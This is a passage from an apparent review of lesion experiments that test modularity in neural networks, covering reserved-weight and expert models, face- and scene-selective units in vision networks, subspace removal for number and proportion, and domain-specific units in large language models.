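The researchers also left some of the Spanish unlabelled, so that it could change any weight. When 20% was unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, the lesioned model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. In a model trained with full labels, Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights even when they applied no mask. Once a module has begun to form, further learning of the same kind may therefore occur mostly within it.

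The researchers then did the same for biology in a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, and tested how quickly the lesioned model could relearn the subject. It took 350 steps of retraining, with 92 million tokens of biology, to match an ordinary model, which had originally seen about 137 million. A model trained without the biology articles took 325 steps. When the researchers instead disrupted an ordinary model's internal representations of biology after training, it relearnt the subject in only 50 steps, so the disruption had probably left much of its knowledge intact.

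Relearning speed is therefore a useful check on lesions in ordinary networks. If a network fails on animals after a lesion but recovers after a few training steps, the lesion may have blocked access to knowledge held elsewhere. Cloud and colleagues cite evidence that language models pruned to remove a concept can relearn it very quickly.

### Networks divided into experts

A model can have a part built for one topic and not need that part to handle the topic. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with two feed-forward networks in each layer, one for stories that mention trees or forests and one for all other stories. Some forest stories had no label, and these went to the general network. Removing the forest network then made the model better at forest stories, because the general network had learnt from many more stories, including the unlabelled ones. The lesion correctly showed that the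 model did not need the network built for forest stories.

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) divided ordinary language models into four experts, named Language, Logic, Social and World after networks in the human brain. They made four copies of every layer and used a small router to select which copy processed each token. They first trained the experts on 3,055 examples in which a label assigned each sentence to an expert, then trained the router on the same examples. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 examples without such labels, and the experts largely kept their roles.

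Removing the Logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two sets of maths problems, while removing the Social expert slightly improved it. The drop is good evidence of specialisation, because if the experts had been interchangeable, the others could have processed Logic's tokens equally well. However, the Social expert is a weaker control than its equal size to Logic suggests, because it handles few of the tokens in a maths problem, so removing it changes much less of the computation.

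Other lesions gave less clear results. Removing the Language expert impaired performance on every benchmark. All the benchmarks consist of text, so they cannot be used to test what the model does well without language, and the result doesn't establish that the expert is a general resource. On two broader collections of tests, some groups of tasks depended on one expert and others on several.

Ordinary language models have given less selective results. Jamaa and colleagues removed the 1% of units that responded most to hard sums, and this harmed maths no more than removing random units did. The comparison is rough, because each expert makes up a quarter of the divided model's layers, so removing one is a far larger lesion. A closer comparison would be with a model that AlKhamissi and colleagues trained on the same data, with four experts but no assigned roles. If removing one of its experts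 also impaired mainly maths, the selectivity would not depend on assigning roles.

They also tested whether localizers could find the experts. A contrast between hard and easy tasks correctly picked out units in the Logic expert. The language localizer favoured the Language expert in early layers but the World expert in later ones. The localizer for reasoning about beliefs found the Social expert poorly, though better in the larger model. That localizer may have been too weak, since it used only ten pairs of stories, compared with 240 pairs for language. The Social expert may also do less of this reasoning than its name implies, since the researchers know how they wired and labelled the experts but still have to find out what each one does.

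### Looking for structure before looking for failures

The microprocessor is divided into circuits for operations that many games share, so a search for transistors whose removal stops only one game would miss an adding circuit that every game needs. Several older methods start from a network's structure and then examine what each part does.

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás and colleagues froze the weights of a trained network and learnt a mask for one task. Each weight has a probability of staying in the network, and a penalty keeps this probability low unless the task needs the weight. The final mask keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. Inverting the mask removes the weights it kept and restores the rest. If the removed weights are exclusive to the task, the network should fail on that task and still perform the others.

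Masks can also show whether a network reuses weights for the same operation. Suppose a network learns to add a and b in some problems and c and d in others, and the mask for each kind of problem keeps 30% of the weights. The two masks would share about 9% of all the weights by chance (0.3 × 0.3). An overlap of 28% would suggest a single adder that serves both kinds of problem, while an overlap near 9% would suggest two separate adders. Lesioning two separate adders could produce a clean double dissociation between the two kinds of problem. Each adder would count as a module, because only one kind of problem needs it, but both would perform the same operation.

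A mask search covers so many combinations of weights that it may also find one that can do the task but that the intact network does not use for it. Running the same search on a network with shuffled weights would show how easily this happens.

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* clusters units into groups, then lesions each group. It compares these lesions with lesions to random groups, using the average drop in accuracy and the range of drops across classes. If the average range were 30 points for the clustered groups and 10 for the random groups, the effect measure would be 3. A value above 1 suggests that the clusters are more closely tied to particular classes than random groups are. However, a lesion that does no damage has a range of zero, so clusters can score higher because removing them does more damage overall. Using random groups whose removal causes the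 same average drop in accuracy would separate this effect from class specificity.

In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, on many short cognitive tasks. To look for clusters, they grouped units by the tasks in which their activity varied, then lesioned each group. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* uses the same network design, in which 256 recurrent units receive two stimuli and a signal to hold still, and an output ring of 32 units gives the direction of the response.

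*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024) repeated the cluster lesions and explained their effects by what the tasks have in common. Its networks developed a characteristic pattern of changing activity for each subtask, such as holding something in memory, sorting stimuli into categories or responding in the opposite direction. They reused these patterns across tasks. If so, a lesion that destroys the memory pattern should impair every task that needs memory. A researcher who tested only one such task would mistake a shared operation for a module specific to that task, as with the Donkey Kong transistor.

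*Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* describes a 256-unit network in which the researchers silenced each cluster in turn, then silenced everything except that cluster. Leaving only one cluster active tests whether it is enough for a task, which a lesion to that cluster can't show. A cluster's role in the same task could differ considerably depending on which of the network's inputs carried the stimulus.

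### False positives and false negatives

These cases suggest a check for each kind of error.

| Error | How it arises | Check |
|---|---|---|
| False positive: a shared component seems to serve one category | The few comparison categories do not use its operation | Test many more categories, including some that should need the operation |
| False positive: a component seems to do something unique to its category | The network has several copies of one operation | Put one copy in place of another and see whether the task survives |
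| False negative: a module seems to be a general resource | The rest of the network has come to rely on it | Retrain briefly, and do the same to a normally trained network |
| False negative: a module seems to be a general resource | Every test task needs it | Include tasks that can do without it |
| False negative: removing the selected units has no selective effect | The localizer selected the wrong units | Select units by their effect on the answer |

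The networks with reserved parts test only half of the usual procedure, because the researchers already knew which units to remove, whereas in an ordinary network they would first have to find them. In a fuller test, a second team would receive the Wikipedia model without being told where the biology units are. The team would choose candidates by attribution patching, lesion them, and learn how many of the reserved units they had found. Their success rate would probably overestimate how well the procedure works on ordinary networks, where any modules are likely to have less distinct boundaries. False positives are harder to measure this way, because nobody can guarantee that an ordinary network has no biology module of its own.

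## Lesions of face, object and scene recognition in vision networks

Ordinary image-recognition networks have no known modules, but the effects of lesions to them can be compared with those of brain damage that impairs face recognition. The fusiform face area, on the underside of the temporal lobe, responds about twice as strongly to faces as to other things. Damage there can cause prosopagnosia, a selective loss of the ability to recognise faces. Another region, the parahippocampal place area, responds most to scenes. Neuroscientists disagree about whether such regions are modules. Researchers can't prevent a person from ever seeing faces, but they can train a network on images without faces, or only on faces, and then remove chosen units to see which abilities are lost.

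### Two readings of the face area

The MIT neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher defends the modular view that the face area is specialised for recognising faces and perhaps does nothing else. In one version of this view, the brain first determines whether an image is a face, and only then analyses its features with machinery reserved for faces. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026), a study of macaques, still describes specialised versus general-purpose mechanisms as a central debate in the field.

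In *Complementary neural representations for faces and words*, Plaut and Behrmann defend a graded view of specialization, in which a region can be "optimized for, but not necessarily dedicated to" one function. They compare faces with written words, which mainly activate a region in the left hemisphere that nearly mirrors the position of the face area. Houses and cars also activate the face area to some extent, and checkerboards and pictures of objects also activate the word area. They also describe a simulated network in which faces and words cooperate and compete as their representations form, which accounts for both their similarities and their differences.

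Some patient data fit a distributed account. Two people with prosopagnosia took an extra 104 and 241 milliseconds to read a word aloud for each additional letter, compared with about 10 in healthy readers. If separate modules handled faces and words, damage to the face module should not slow reading. However, a natural lesion can extend across two neighbouring modules and impair both abilities. It is also unclear how often the two impairments occur together, because few researchers have tested patients on both abilities.

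If the components that matter most for recognizing faces form a module, lesioning them should leave recognition of everything else nearly intact. If they are merely optimized for faces, the lesion should also impair recognition of other categories, to the extent that it depends on the same components.

### A network trained on faces and objects

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network would process faces separately from objects if nothing in its design required it to. They trained one network on face recognition, one on object recognition and one on both. All three used the standard VGG16 design, in which each filter checks every position in the image for one pattern. The network trained on both tasks learnt to identify 1,714 people and sort objects into 423 categories.

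The networks trained on a single task did poorly on the other one. Features that can tell a chair from a bicycle are evidently not enough to tell two people apart, and vice versa. A network that does both tasks therefore has to learn more than either task alone requires, though it could still use every filter for both.

To find out whether it did, Dobs and colleagues ranked the filters in a layer by how much removing them impaired face recognition, and again for object recognition. They then removed the top 20% in each ranking. Removing the filters ranked highest for faces was bound to impair face recognition, so the effect on object recognition is more informative. In the early layers, the two tasks depended largely on the same filters. The separation between them grew through the network, and in the late layers each lesion mainly impaired its own task.

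The size of the lesion limits what this result can show about the late layers. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 filters, and each lesion removes about 102 of them. If the two rankings were unrelated, about 20 filters would appear in both top groups by chance. Even if the groups did not overlap at all, they would contain only 40% of the layer, and the other 60% could serve both tasks. The result therefore shows that the most important filters for each task are mostly different, but many of the remaining filters could still be shared.

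Dobs and colleagues call the segregation spontaneous because they had not reserved any part of the network for faces. Kanwisher, who worked on the study, told MIT News in *An optimized solution for face recognition*, "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network." But the researchers did train the network on a separate task of naming individual people, with its own labels and photographs. The network learnt face features because of this training, so "spontaneous" describes only where it put them. Since the face and object pictures came from different collections, some filters may also have specialised in the style of one collection. Testing the lesioned network on faces in ordinary photographs would show whether this matters.

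The two tasks share the network's early layers and separate later, so a lesion to an early filter that detects edges would impair both. In the late layers, the face filters come close to being a module. A researcher would therefore conclude that recognition was fully shared after lesioning only the early layers, but modular after lesioning only the late ones.

Dobs and colleagues also trained networks on objects together with either food or cars, and found segregation there too, though weaker than for faces. This makes it less likely that faces differ in kind from other categories. It also makes it harder to use the networks to explain the brain, because brain imaging has found no highly selective region for cars. If training for a task tends to produce specialised components, something else must explain why people have a face area but no car area. Most people get far more practice at telling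 faces apart than cars, which may be enough to explain the difference.

Miao (2025) designed a follow-up that removes the top 20% of filters for one task from the same network's last convolutional layer, then retrains the network on one or both tasks. The filters were missing either only at the start of retraining or throughout. If a new set of face filters forms elsewhere in the layer, the separation results from what the network has to learn, and the original filters were not specially suited to faces. If face recognition instead comes to depend on former object filters, the two tasks need less separation than the first lesion suggested.

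### Face units in a network without labels

In the network of Dobs and colleagues, the training labels already distinguished faces from objects. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, trained AlexNet, a smaller image network, without labels. They used 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection and a self-supervised method called Barlow Twins. The network receives two distorted versions of each photograph and turns each into a list of numbers. Training pushes each number to agree across the two versions and to be uncorrelated with the other numbers in the list. The network therefore learns to give different photographs different lists without any labels for what they show.

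The researchers then used a localizer with 288 pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written words, plus scrambled images. They classed a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other five kinds of image, and did the same for bodies, scenes and words. In one late layer, 35.7% of units were selective for one of these four categories. In an untrained network, 14.6% were, but their preferences were weaker and did not hold for a second set of pictures.

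The network was trained without labels, so it had no category outputs. To add them, Prince and colleagues froze the network and trained one more layer on top of its last 4,096 units. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, this layer computes a weighted sum of the units' activations. During training, a penalty on the total size of the weights pushed most of them towards zero, and 85.4% ended up below 0.001, so an average category depended on only about 600 units. The correct category was among the five highest-scoring categories 61.5% of the time, less than one percentage point lower than without the penalty.

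They next set all the face-selective units in every layer to zero, tested the network without retraining it, and repeated this for the other groups of units. ImageNet has no category for faces, so they used half of the test pictures to find the ten categories that each lesion harmed most and the other half to measure the harm. Removing the face units lowered accuracy on the ten categories most sensitive to that lesion by 53.2 percentage points, whereas removing the scene units raised it by 2.4 points.

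Prince and colleagues report that the results also held with an ordinary readout that could use every unit, so they aren't explained by the sparse readout, which forces each category to depend on few units. Much of the information about different categories must therefore be in different units of the network itself.

General damage also explains the results poorly. If some categories were simply more fragile, every lesion should have produced a similar pattern of losses across the 1,000 categories. Instead, the correlation between the losses from the face and scene lesions was −0.21, and the average over all pairs of lesions was 0.02. Removing the same number of random units produced no meaningful differences between categories. The study did not include a random lesion large enough to match the overall damage, but the low correlations address much of the same concern.

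The categories that failed are a reason to treat the units' names with caution. Removing face units most harmed recognition of several dog breeds and of objects that usually appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Removing body units harmed recognition of animals and clothing, removing scene units harmed recognition of places and large objects, and removing word units harmed recognition of insects, padlocks and wallets. A face unit in this network is a unit that responds more to faces than to the other images in the localizer. Since the network never had to recognise a person, the experiment can't show whether the unit matters more for faces than for dogs.

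Removing a group of units reduced accuracy more for categories that normally activated the group more strongly. Across the 1,000 categories, the correlation between activation and change in accuracy averaged −0.57. This is a closer link between activity and importance than some earlier studies of selective units found, perhaps partly because the lesion set activations to zero. Suppose a face unit has an activation of 8 for a face and 0.5 for a scene. Setting it to zero changes its activation by 8 for the face but only 0.5 for the scene, so the lesion barely affects how the network processes scenes.

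This matters for the debate because, on distributed theories, low activity also carries information. The unit's near-silence could help the network recognise a scene by ruling out a face. Silencing the unit can't reveal this, because the unit is already nearly silent for scenes. Replacing its activation with the average, 4.25, would change it by 3.75 for both faces and scenes, and so test both equally. If the network then failed to recognise scenes as well, the face units would be less separate than they look.

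### Separate parts of one feature space

Despite the selective deficits, Prince and colleagues do not regard the face and scene units as independent modules, mainly because all the units in a layer learn together to distinguish all the photographs. What one unit learns therefore depends on what the others have learnt and on which photographs the network has seen. Face units are those most active in the part of the layer's shared feature space where pictures of faces cluster. In their account, the features are distributed because the whole set of pictures shapes all of them, but readout is closer to modular because recognising any one category takes only some of the features.

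They support this with brain scans of eight people looking at natural photographs. They predicted each region's responses from network units with the same preference, allowing only positive weights so that face units could not predict the face area merely by being the opposite of scene units. The predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.58 in the main face area tested and 0.69 in the place area. A network trained only to tell 3,372 people apart did worse on the same face area, at 0.32. If the face area had learnt its features from faces alone, this network should have predicted it better. But the test photographs varied widely in content, and few were chosen to compare one face with another, so a face-trained network might do better on a stricter test of identity.

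A common feature space may seem hard to reconcile with the fact that face-selective cells cluster in one place in the brain. Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, show how such clusters can arise. They took the last 4,096 units of an AlexNet trained to classify objects and fitted a flat grid of 20 by 20 map units to their activity. The method, a self-organizing map, shows the grid one picture at a time. The map unit whose preferred pattern is closest to the picture's pattern wins, and it and its neighbours move closer to the picture:

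new preference = old preference + rate × closeness × (picture − old preference),

where closeness is largest for the winner and shrinks with distance across the grid. After many pictures, neighbouring map units prefer similar things.

The map developed one large area that preferred animals and another that preferred objects, and it also divided by real-world size, as the human visual cortex does. Faces and scenes each produced a local cluster of selective units. The large-scale pattern did not appear when Doshi and Konkle fitted the map to an untrained network or directly to pixels. It did appear for distorted pictures that kept the texture and rough form of animals and objects but were unrecognisable. The maps of animal preference for distorted and original pictures correlated at 0.93, so the division does not require an abstract concept of an animal.

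The clustering was expected, because the method is designed to place similar preferences side by side. The map also shows that a face patch can be a region of a continuous map, without a boundary in the underlying features. Damage to the face patch and damage to the scene patch of such a map would probably cause opposite deficits, as with the topographic maps that Shallice listed among the non-modular causes of double dissociation. A selective deficit after damage to one patch of cortex therefore doesn't show whether the patch is a module.

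In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) later tested how closely the units resemble the brain regions they are named after. They scanned 32 people viewing 40 kinds of picture, chosen to bring out known properties of the face and place areas, and showed the same kinds of picture to eight self-supervised networks. The average response of the face units across the 40 kinds correlated with that of the face area at 0.73, and the average response of the scene units correlated with that of the place area at 0.93. Without the preferred category, the correlations were still 0.59 and 0.83, so the units matched the brain on more than the difference between their preferred category and everything else. For example, the face units and the face area both responded more strongly to round objects than to angular ones, and more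 strongly to animals than to inanimate objects, whether large or small.

The exceptions mostly concern which features make an image count as a face. The human face area responded more to cartoon faces than to objects, but only one of the eight networks did so and four showed the reverse. Eyes alone activated the human region, but the networks' results were mixed. For scenes, the human place area responds more to an empty room than to a collection of furniture. Three networks showed the same pattern and four showed the opposite, perhaps because ImageNet contains almost no empty rooms. Relative to the effect of category, picture size also affected the networks' units more than the brain regions.

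Neither Doshi and Konkle's map nor this comparison involves lesions of the selective units, so they are evidence about how selective responses can arise and what they resemble, but not about what the responses are needed for. Janini and Cichy make the same distinction. They argue that general learning can produce face-selective features, but accept that the face area may still have its own role and its own connections to regions for social understanding.

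### Removing directions for number and proportion

All the lesions described so far removed filters or units, so they could miss a separation between categories that share units but have different directions in activation space. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of separation in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*. They used pictures of 1 to 30 black and white dots to study how image networks represent the total number of dots and the proportion that are white. The networks had not learnt to output either quantity.

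For each quantity, they averaged the network's activity over pictures that differed in the other, and found the one or two directions along which the averages varied most. Together these directions form a subspace. They then trained decoders to read number and proportion from the activity, removed the proportion subspace, and measured how much worse the unchanged number decoder became. They did the same in reverse. The lesion was

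activity after = a − VVᵀ(a − average),

where a is the activity and the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. Subtracting the average first means that the lesion removes only variation between pictures.

The damage should depend on the angle θ between the subspaces. In the simplest case, each quantity has a single direction, and the decoder reads number along the number direction. After the proportion direction is gone, the decoder receives sin²θ of its original signal:

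| Angle between the directions | Share of the number signal left |
|---|---|
| 90° | 100% |
| 60° | 75% |
| 45° | 50% |
| 30° | 25% |

Cho and colleagues tested this in 12 trained networks by distorting the recorded activity to change the angle between the directions for number and proportion by up to 15 degrees either way, while keeping the overlap between responses to different pictures about the same. Larger angles reduced the damage that removing one quantity did to the other. Changing the angle hardly affected the accuracy of newly trained decoders, which makes sense because a new decoder can find a direction that ignores proportion even if number and proportion are not perpendicular. A decoder's success is therefore poor evidence that two kinds of information are independent. When they instead made the responses to different pictures overlap more, accuracy fell and the damage grew.

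Training on natural photographs increased the angle and reduced the overlap in all 12 networks, and self-supervised networks showed the same change. Counting selective units would not have revealed this change. In AlexNet, the share of studied units that were selective for number fell from 7.7% before training to 5.7% after, while the network's accuracy at telling which of two pictures had more dots stayed about the same (84.5% before and 85.4% after). But when the picture with the higher proportion of white dots contained fewer white dots, an untrained network chose the higher proportion 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, and a trained network chose it 60.6% of the time.

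Training did not always help. A network trained on photographs with shuffled labels had a smaller angle and more overlap than an untrained one. Another, trained on random noise, had far more overlap than the normally trained network, yet it chose the higher proportion in 72.5% of the conflicting pairs. It was right on only 52.3% of the pairs without a conflict, so it had not become better at judging proportion in general. Cho and colleagues do not know what caused its unusual score.

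As a control, they removed random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. This control is weak for the same reason that removing a random direction is a weak control in a language model. AlexNet's activity here has 43,264 dimensions, and a random two-dimensional subspace contains on average about 0.005% of the squared length of any pattern, so removing it is bound to have almost no effect.

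The researchers also supplied the decoders, so the damage shows how the information is arranged but not whether the network itself uses it. Another limitation is that number and proportion are two properties of the same picture, whereas faces and scenes are different kinds of picture. One could still extend the method to faces and scenes by finding the directions along which faces differ from one another and those along which scenes do, then removing the face directions and testing whether scene recognition survives. If it did, the network would process faces and scenes separately even where they share every unit.

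### Which results bear on the choice

The two sides of the debate about the face area now disagree little about whether evolution had to build it in. Kanwisher takes the networks as evidence that face recognition may not need an innate mechanism, and thinks the brain has a separate system for faces "because that is what an optimized solution looks like". Prince and colleagues also attribute the separation to general learning. Face-selective units in a self-supervised network are therefore evidence against the idea that a face module must have its own learning rule or be present from birth, but not against the module itself.

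The remaining question is whether the late, face-selective components contribute much to tasks other than face recognition. Object-trained networks perform poorly on faces, which favours the modular reading because it means that telling people apart requires features that object recognition does not supply. The separation in the late layers of the network trained on both faces and objects also favours this reading. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (2026) adds evidence from the brain. The researchers fitted a separate network to the responses of each visual region, and the one fitted to the face area identified faces best, outperforming even a network trained for a task.

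The dog breeds are the best evidence for the graded reading. Units that the localizer identified as face units were necessary for recognising animals, and how much each category depended on them varied with how strongly it activated them. We would expect this if the units were optimized for faces, or for something faces and dogs share, but not dedicated to them. A defender of modules could reply that dogs have faces, so a face module would help to identify them. Testing the network on pictures of dogs with their heads hidden would help to check this. If removing the face units impaired recognition of these pictures as much as of whole dogs, the units must do something besides analyze faces.

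The two main lesion studies also have different gaps. Dobs and colleagues tested the recognition of individual people but compared faces only with objects as a whole, while Prince and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 separate categories, none of which was a face. An experiment could fill both gaps by removing the face filters from a network trained to recognize both faces and objects, then reporting the loss for faces and for every object category. A loss of 50 points on faces and no more than 2 on any object category would be strong evidence for a module. If faces lost 50 points, dog breeds 30 and cats 20, with smaller losses on other animals, the graded reading would fit better.

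The experiment would be even more informative in a network trained without labels on a wide range of objects and on many people, each photographed many times. Prince and colleagues predict that such a network would learn to tell people apart without any additional training objective. If it did, and its face filters were not needed for anything else, general learning would have produced a face module in Kanwisher's full sense.

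## Lesions of language and reasoning in large language models

A language model learns mostly from one task, predicting the next token of a text. Predicting a single page of a novel can require grammar, arithmetic and an understanding of people's motives, but the task doesn't require the model to keep these abilities separate. Brain-imaging studies in people link such abilities to different networks of brain regions: one for language, one for formal reasoning such as logic and mathematics, one for predicting how physical objects behave, and one for reasoning about other people's minds. Several groups have looked for a similar division in language models and reached conflicting conclusions.

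### Four domains in six models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report the strongest evidence for modules in ordinary language models. They tested six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning, 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. Each task consists of minimal pairs, nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. For example, the model has to complete "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =", or say how Ali feels after winning a competition and after losing it.

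For each task, the researchers used attribution patching to score every hidden unit in the model's feed-forward layers. They kept the top 0.1%, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 units depending on the model, and compared the sets for different tasks:

overlap = units in both sets / units in either set.

The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. When a clustering algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains.

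They then lesioned the units selected for one task while the model performed another, by giving each unit the activation it would have had on the other prompt of the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. All six models showed the same pattern.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Its units lesioned: loss on the same domain | Its units lesioned: loss on other domains | Other domains' units lesioned: loss on this domain |
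|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

General damage can't easily explain these results. A lesion from another domain serves as a size-matched control because it changes the same number of units, mostly in the same middle and late layers. If language tasks were simply easier to disrupt, lesions from every domain should have impaired them. Han and colleagues also averaged over all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks rather than picking out extreme cases. The exception is social reasoning, where the lesion differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

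The average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning. The 20 formal reasoning tasks form 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within a domain, and giving each domain equal weight lowers the average to 19.1 points. Nine of the 20 tasks are arithmetic, and several differ only in whether the numbers appear as digits or words. If a lesion that impairs "132 - 129" also impairs the same kind of problem in words, that is evidence that the model has shared units for subtraction, but weaker evidence that it has a module for formal reasoning as a whole. Losses on logic tasks after lesioning arithmetic units, and on code tasks after lesioning logic units, would be more informative.

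### How much overlap to expect

An overlap of 12.9% means that two typical tasks from the same domain share roughly 23% of their selected units. Each domain therefore looks more like a group of partly overlapping sets than a single block of units.

The overlap between domains is small but far above chance. If two tasks each select a share p of the units at random, their expected overlap on this measure is

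chance overlap = p / (2 − p).

When p is 0.1%, the overlap expected by chance is 0.05%, so the observed 3.0% is about 60 times chance. Part of the excess may arise because the important units for every domain are concentrated in similar layers. But even if the important units for every task came from the same tenth of the network, the overlap expected by chance would be only about 0.5%. The domains therefore share some important units, and physical reasoning shares the most with the others.

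Whether a model looks modular also depends on how many units the researcher selects. The overlaps below are averages across all six models, and the losses are for one of them, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with each domain weighted equally.

| Units selected for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Chance overlap | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
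| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

With the smallest sets, overlap is more than five times as high within domains as across them. With the largest, it is only 1.4 times as high, or about 1.5 times after subtracting chance. The losses are still more selective than the overlap, at 43.0 points within the domain and 16.6 in others, which suggests that many of the shared units near the bottom of each list have little effect. Even so, 16.6 points is too large a loss to consider the other domains intact. The most influential units are fairly specific to a domain, much more so than the many weaker ones.

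### What minimal pairs leave out

Attribution patching misses any unit that is equally active on both prompts, however much the model needs it, so the lesion misses it too. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 whenever the prompt contains a subtraction. Swapping its activation between "132 - 129" and "130 - 129" replaces 5 with 5, which changes nothing. Units for reading the question, recognising its format or keeping track of its grammar could therefore serve all four domains without appearing in the results.

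Han and colleagues' near-perfect separation of language from reasoning doesn't show that the model can reason without the components it uses to understand text. Lesioning the language units lowered accuracy in other domains by only 0.5 points, although a model must process language to understand a story about Ali. Minimal pairs cancel out processing common to all sentences, and the language units found with them help to choose between "is" and "are" or "boy" and "boys". In the model that AlKhamissi and colleagues divided into experts, removing the whole Language expert lowered performance on every benchmark. That lesion was far larger, but it also removed the processing common to all sentences.

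The replacement values also make the domains look more dependent on the selected units than they are. An activation from the other prompt supplies evidence for the wrong answer. When the researchers instead gave the units in the Qwen model their average activation, or set them to zero, the losses were much smaller:

| Domain | Activation from the other prompt | Average activation | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
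| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

These losses are on tasks in the same domain. Lesions with average or zero values lowered accuracy in other domains by less than one point, so the separation does not depend on the replacement value. But a model that loses 1.8 points on physical reasoning without the information in the selected units can still do most of the tasks. The selected 0.1% of units can strongly influence the answer, but they are evidently not all that a domain requires. Using average values to repeat the larger lesions in the earlier table would test whether one domain requires a larger set of units that the others do not.

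Some of the selected units may help produce particular kinds of answer. The researchers scored units at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. Most arithmetic answers are numbers, while answers about physical events are words such as "floats" or "melt". Many of the formal tasks could therefore share units that make numbers more likely but do none of the reasoning. Asking the model to answer every task with the letter A or B would test this. If tasks in the same domain still shared units, the vocabulary of the answers could not be the reason.

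### The comparison with GPT-2

The pattern could also arise because prompts in one domain use similar words. To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis with GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that can do most of the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. It answered both prompts of a pair correctly 77% of the time for language, but only 3% of the time for formal reasoning, 5% for physical reasoning and 9% for social reasoning. The reasoning scores were below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts.

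Overlap in GPT-2 was 2.67 times as high within domains as across them, but only 1.57 times as high when the language tasks were excluded. Language was therefore separate from the three kinds of reasoning, but those three were not clearly separate from each other, so the same prompts don't produce four distinct domains in every model.

This is weaker evidence that the domains reflect reasoning. If GPT-2 hardly responds to the difference between two prompts, attribution patching has little to measure, and the selected units will be mostly noise. A large model could respond to the difference through a shallow cue, such as the word "lost", without inferring how Ali feels. GPT-2 is also about 200 times smaller than the smallest of the other models. A better comparison would use copies of one large model saved at different points in its training, because they have the same size and design. If the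 domains appeared when the model began to respond to the changed word, but before it could answer correctly, they would not require reasoning.

The researchers also used four measures of how similar the prompts were in wording and meaning. None recovered the domains as well as the overlap between units did. Being in the same domain still predicted higher overlap after controlling for similarity, but the effect was much smaller when controlling for whole-sentence similarity (a standardised coefficient of 0.14) than for the other three measures (0.38 to 0.47). Similar meaning may therefore account for part of the pattern, though not all of it.

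### Circuits without a common core

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for a division between language and reasoning and found much less of one. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of their tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of an invented word. Five others tested uses of language, such as recalling a capital city, tracking which box holds an apple, or choosing a year later than 1842.

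For each task, they found a circuit, here a small set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers that is enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. They kept the connections in the circuit working normally and replaced the signals in all others with signals from the other prompt of a minimal pair. They then calculated

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on the other prompt) / (full model's score − score on the other prompt).

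Suppose the full model prefers the right verb by 0.8 and, given the other prompt, the wrong one by 0.8. If the model with only the circuit intact prefers the right verb by 0.56, faithfulness is (0.56 + 0.8) / (0.8 + 0.8), or 85%. Hanna and colleagues used the smallest circuit that reached this level for each task. The circuit for subject–verb agreement contained 0.71% of the model's connections on average, and the largest contained about 3%.

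If the models had a module for the form of language, the circuits for the five form tasks should overlap heavily. Their median overlap was 15%, compared with 11% between form tasks and other tasks. Nearly all the overlaps were above chance, but few were large. The circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming the country from its capital overlapped by 43%, and those for three tasks that require keeping track of objects or people overlapped by an average of 27%. The circuits grouped more clearly by specific operation than by whether the task involved language or reasoning.

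Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks, which separated the form tasks from the rest more clearly. The median faithfulness was 0.11 when a circuit for one form task was run on another, and 0.14 when a circuit for one non-form task was run on another. Between the two groups, it was only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When the researchers clustered the tasks by which circuits performed them best, all the form tasks were grouped together.

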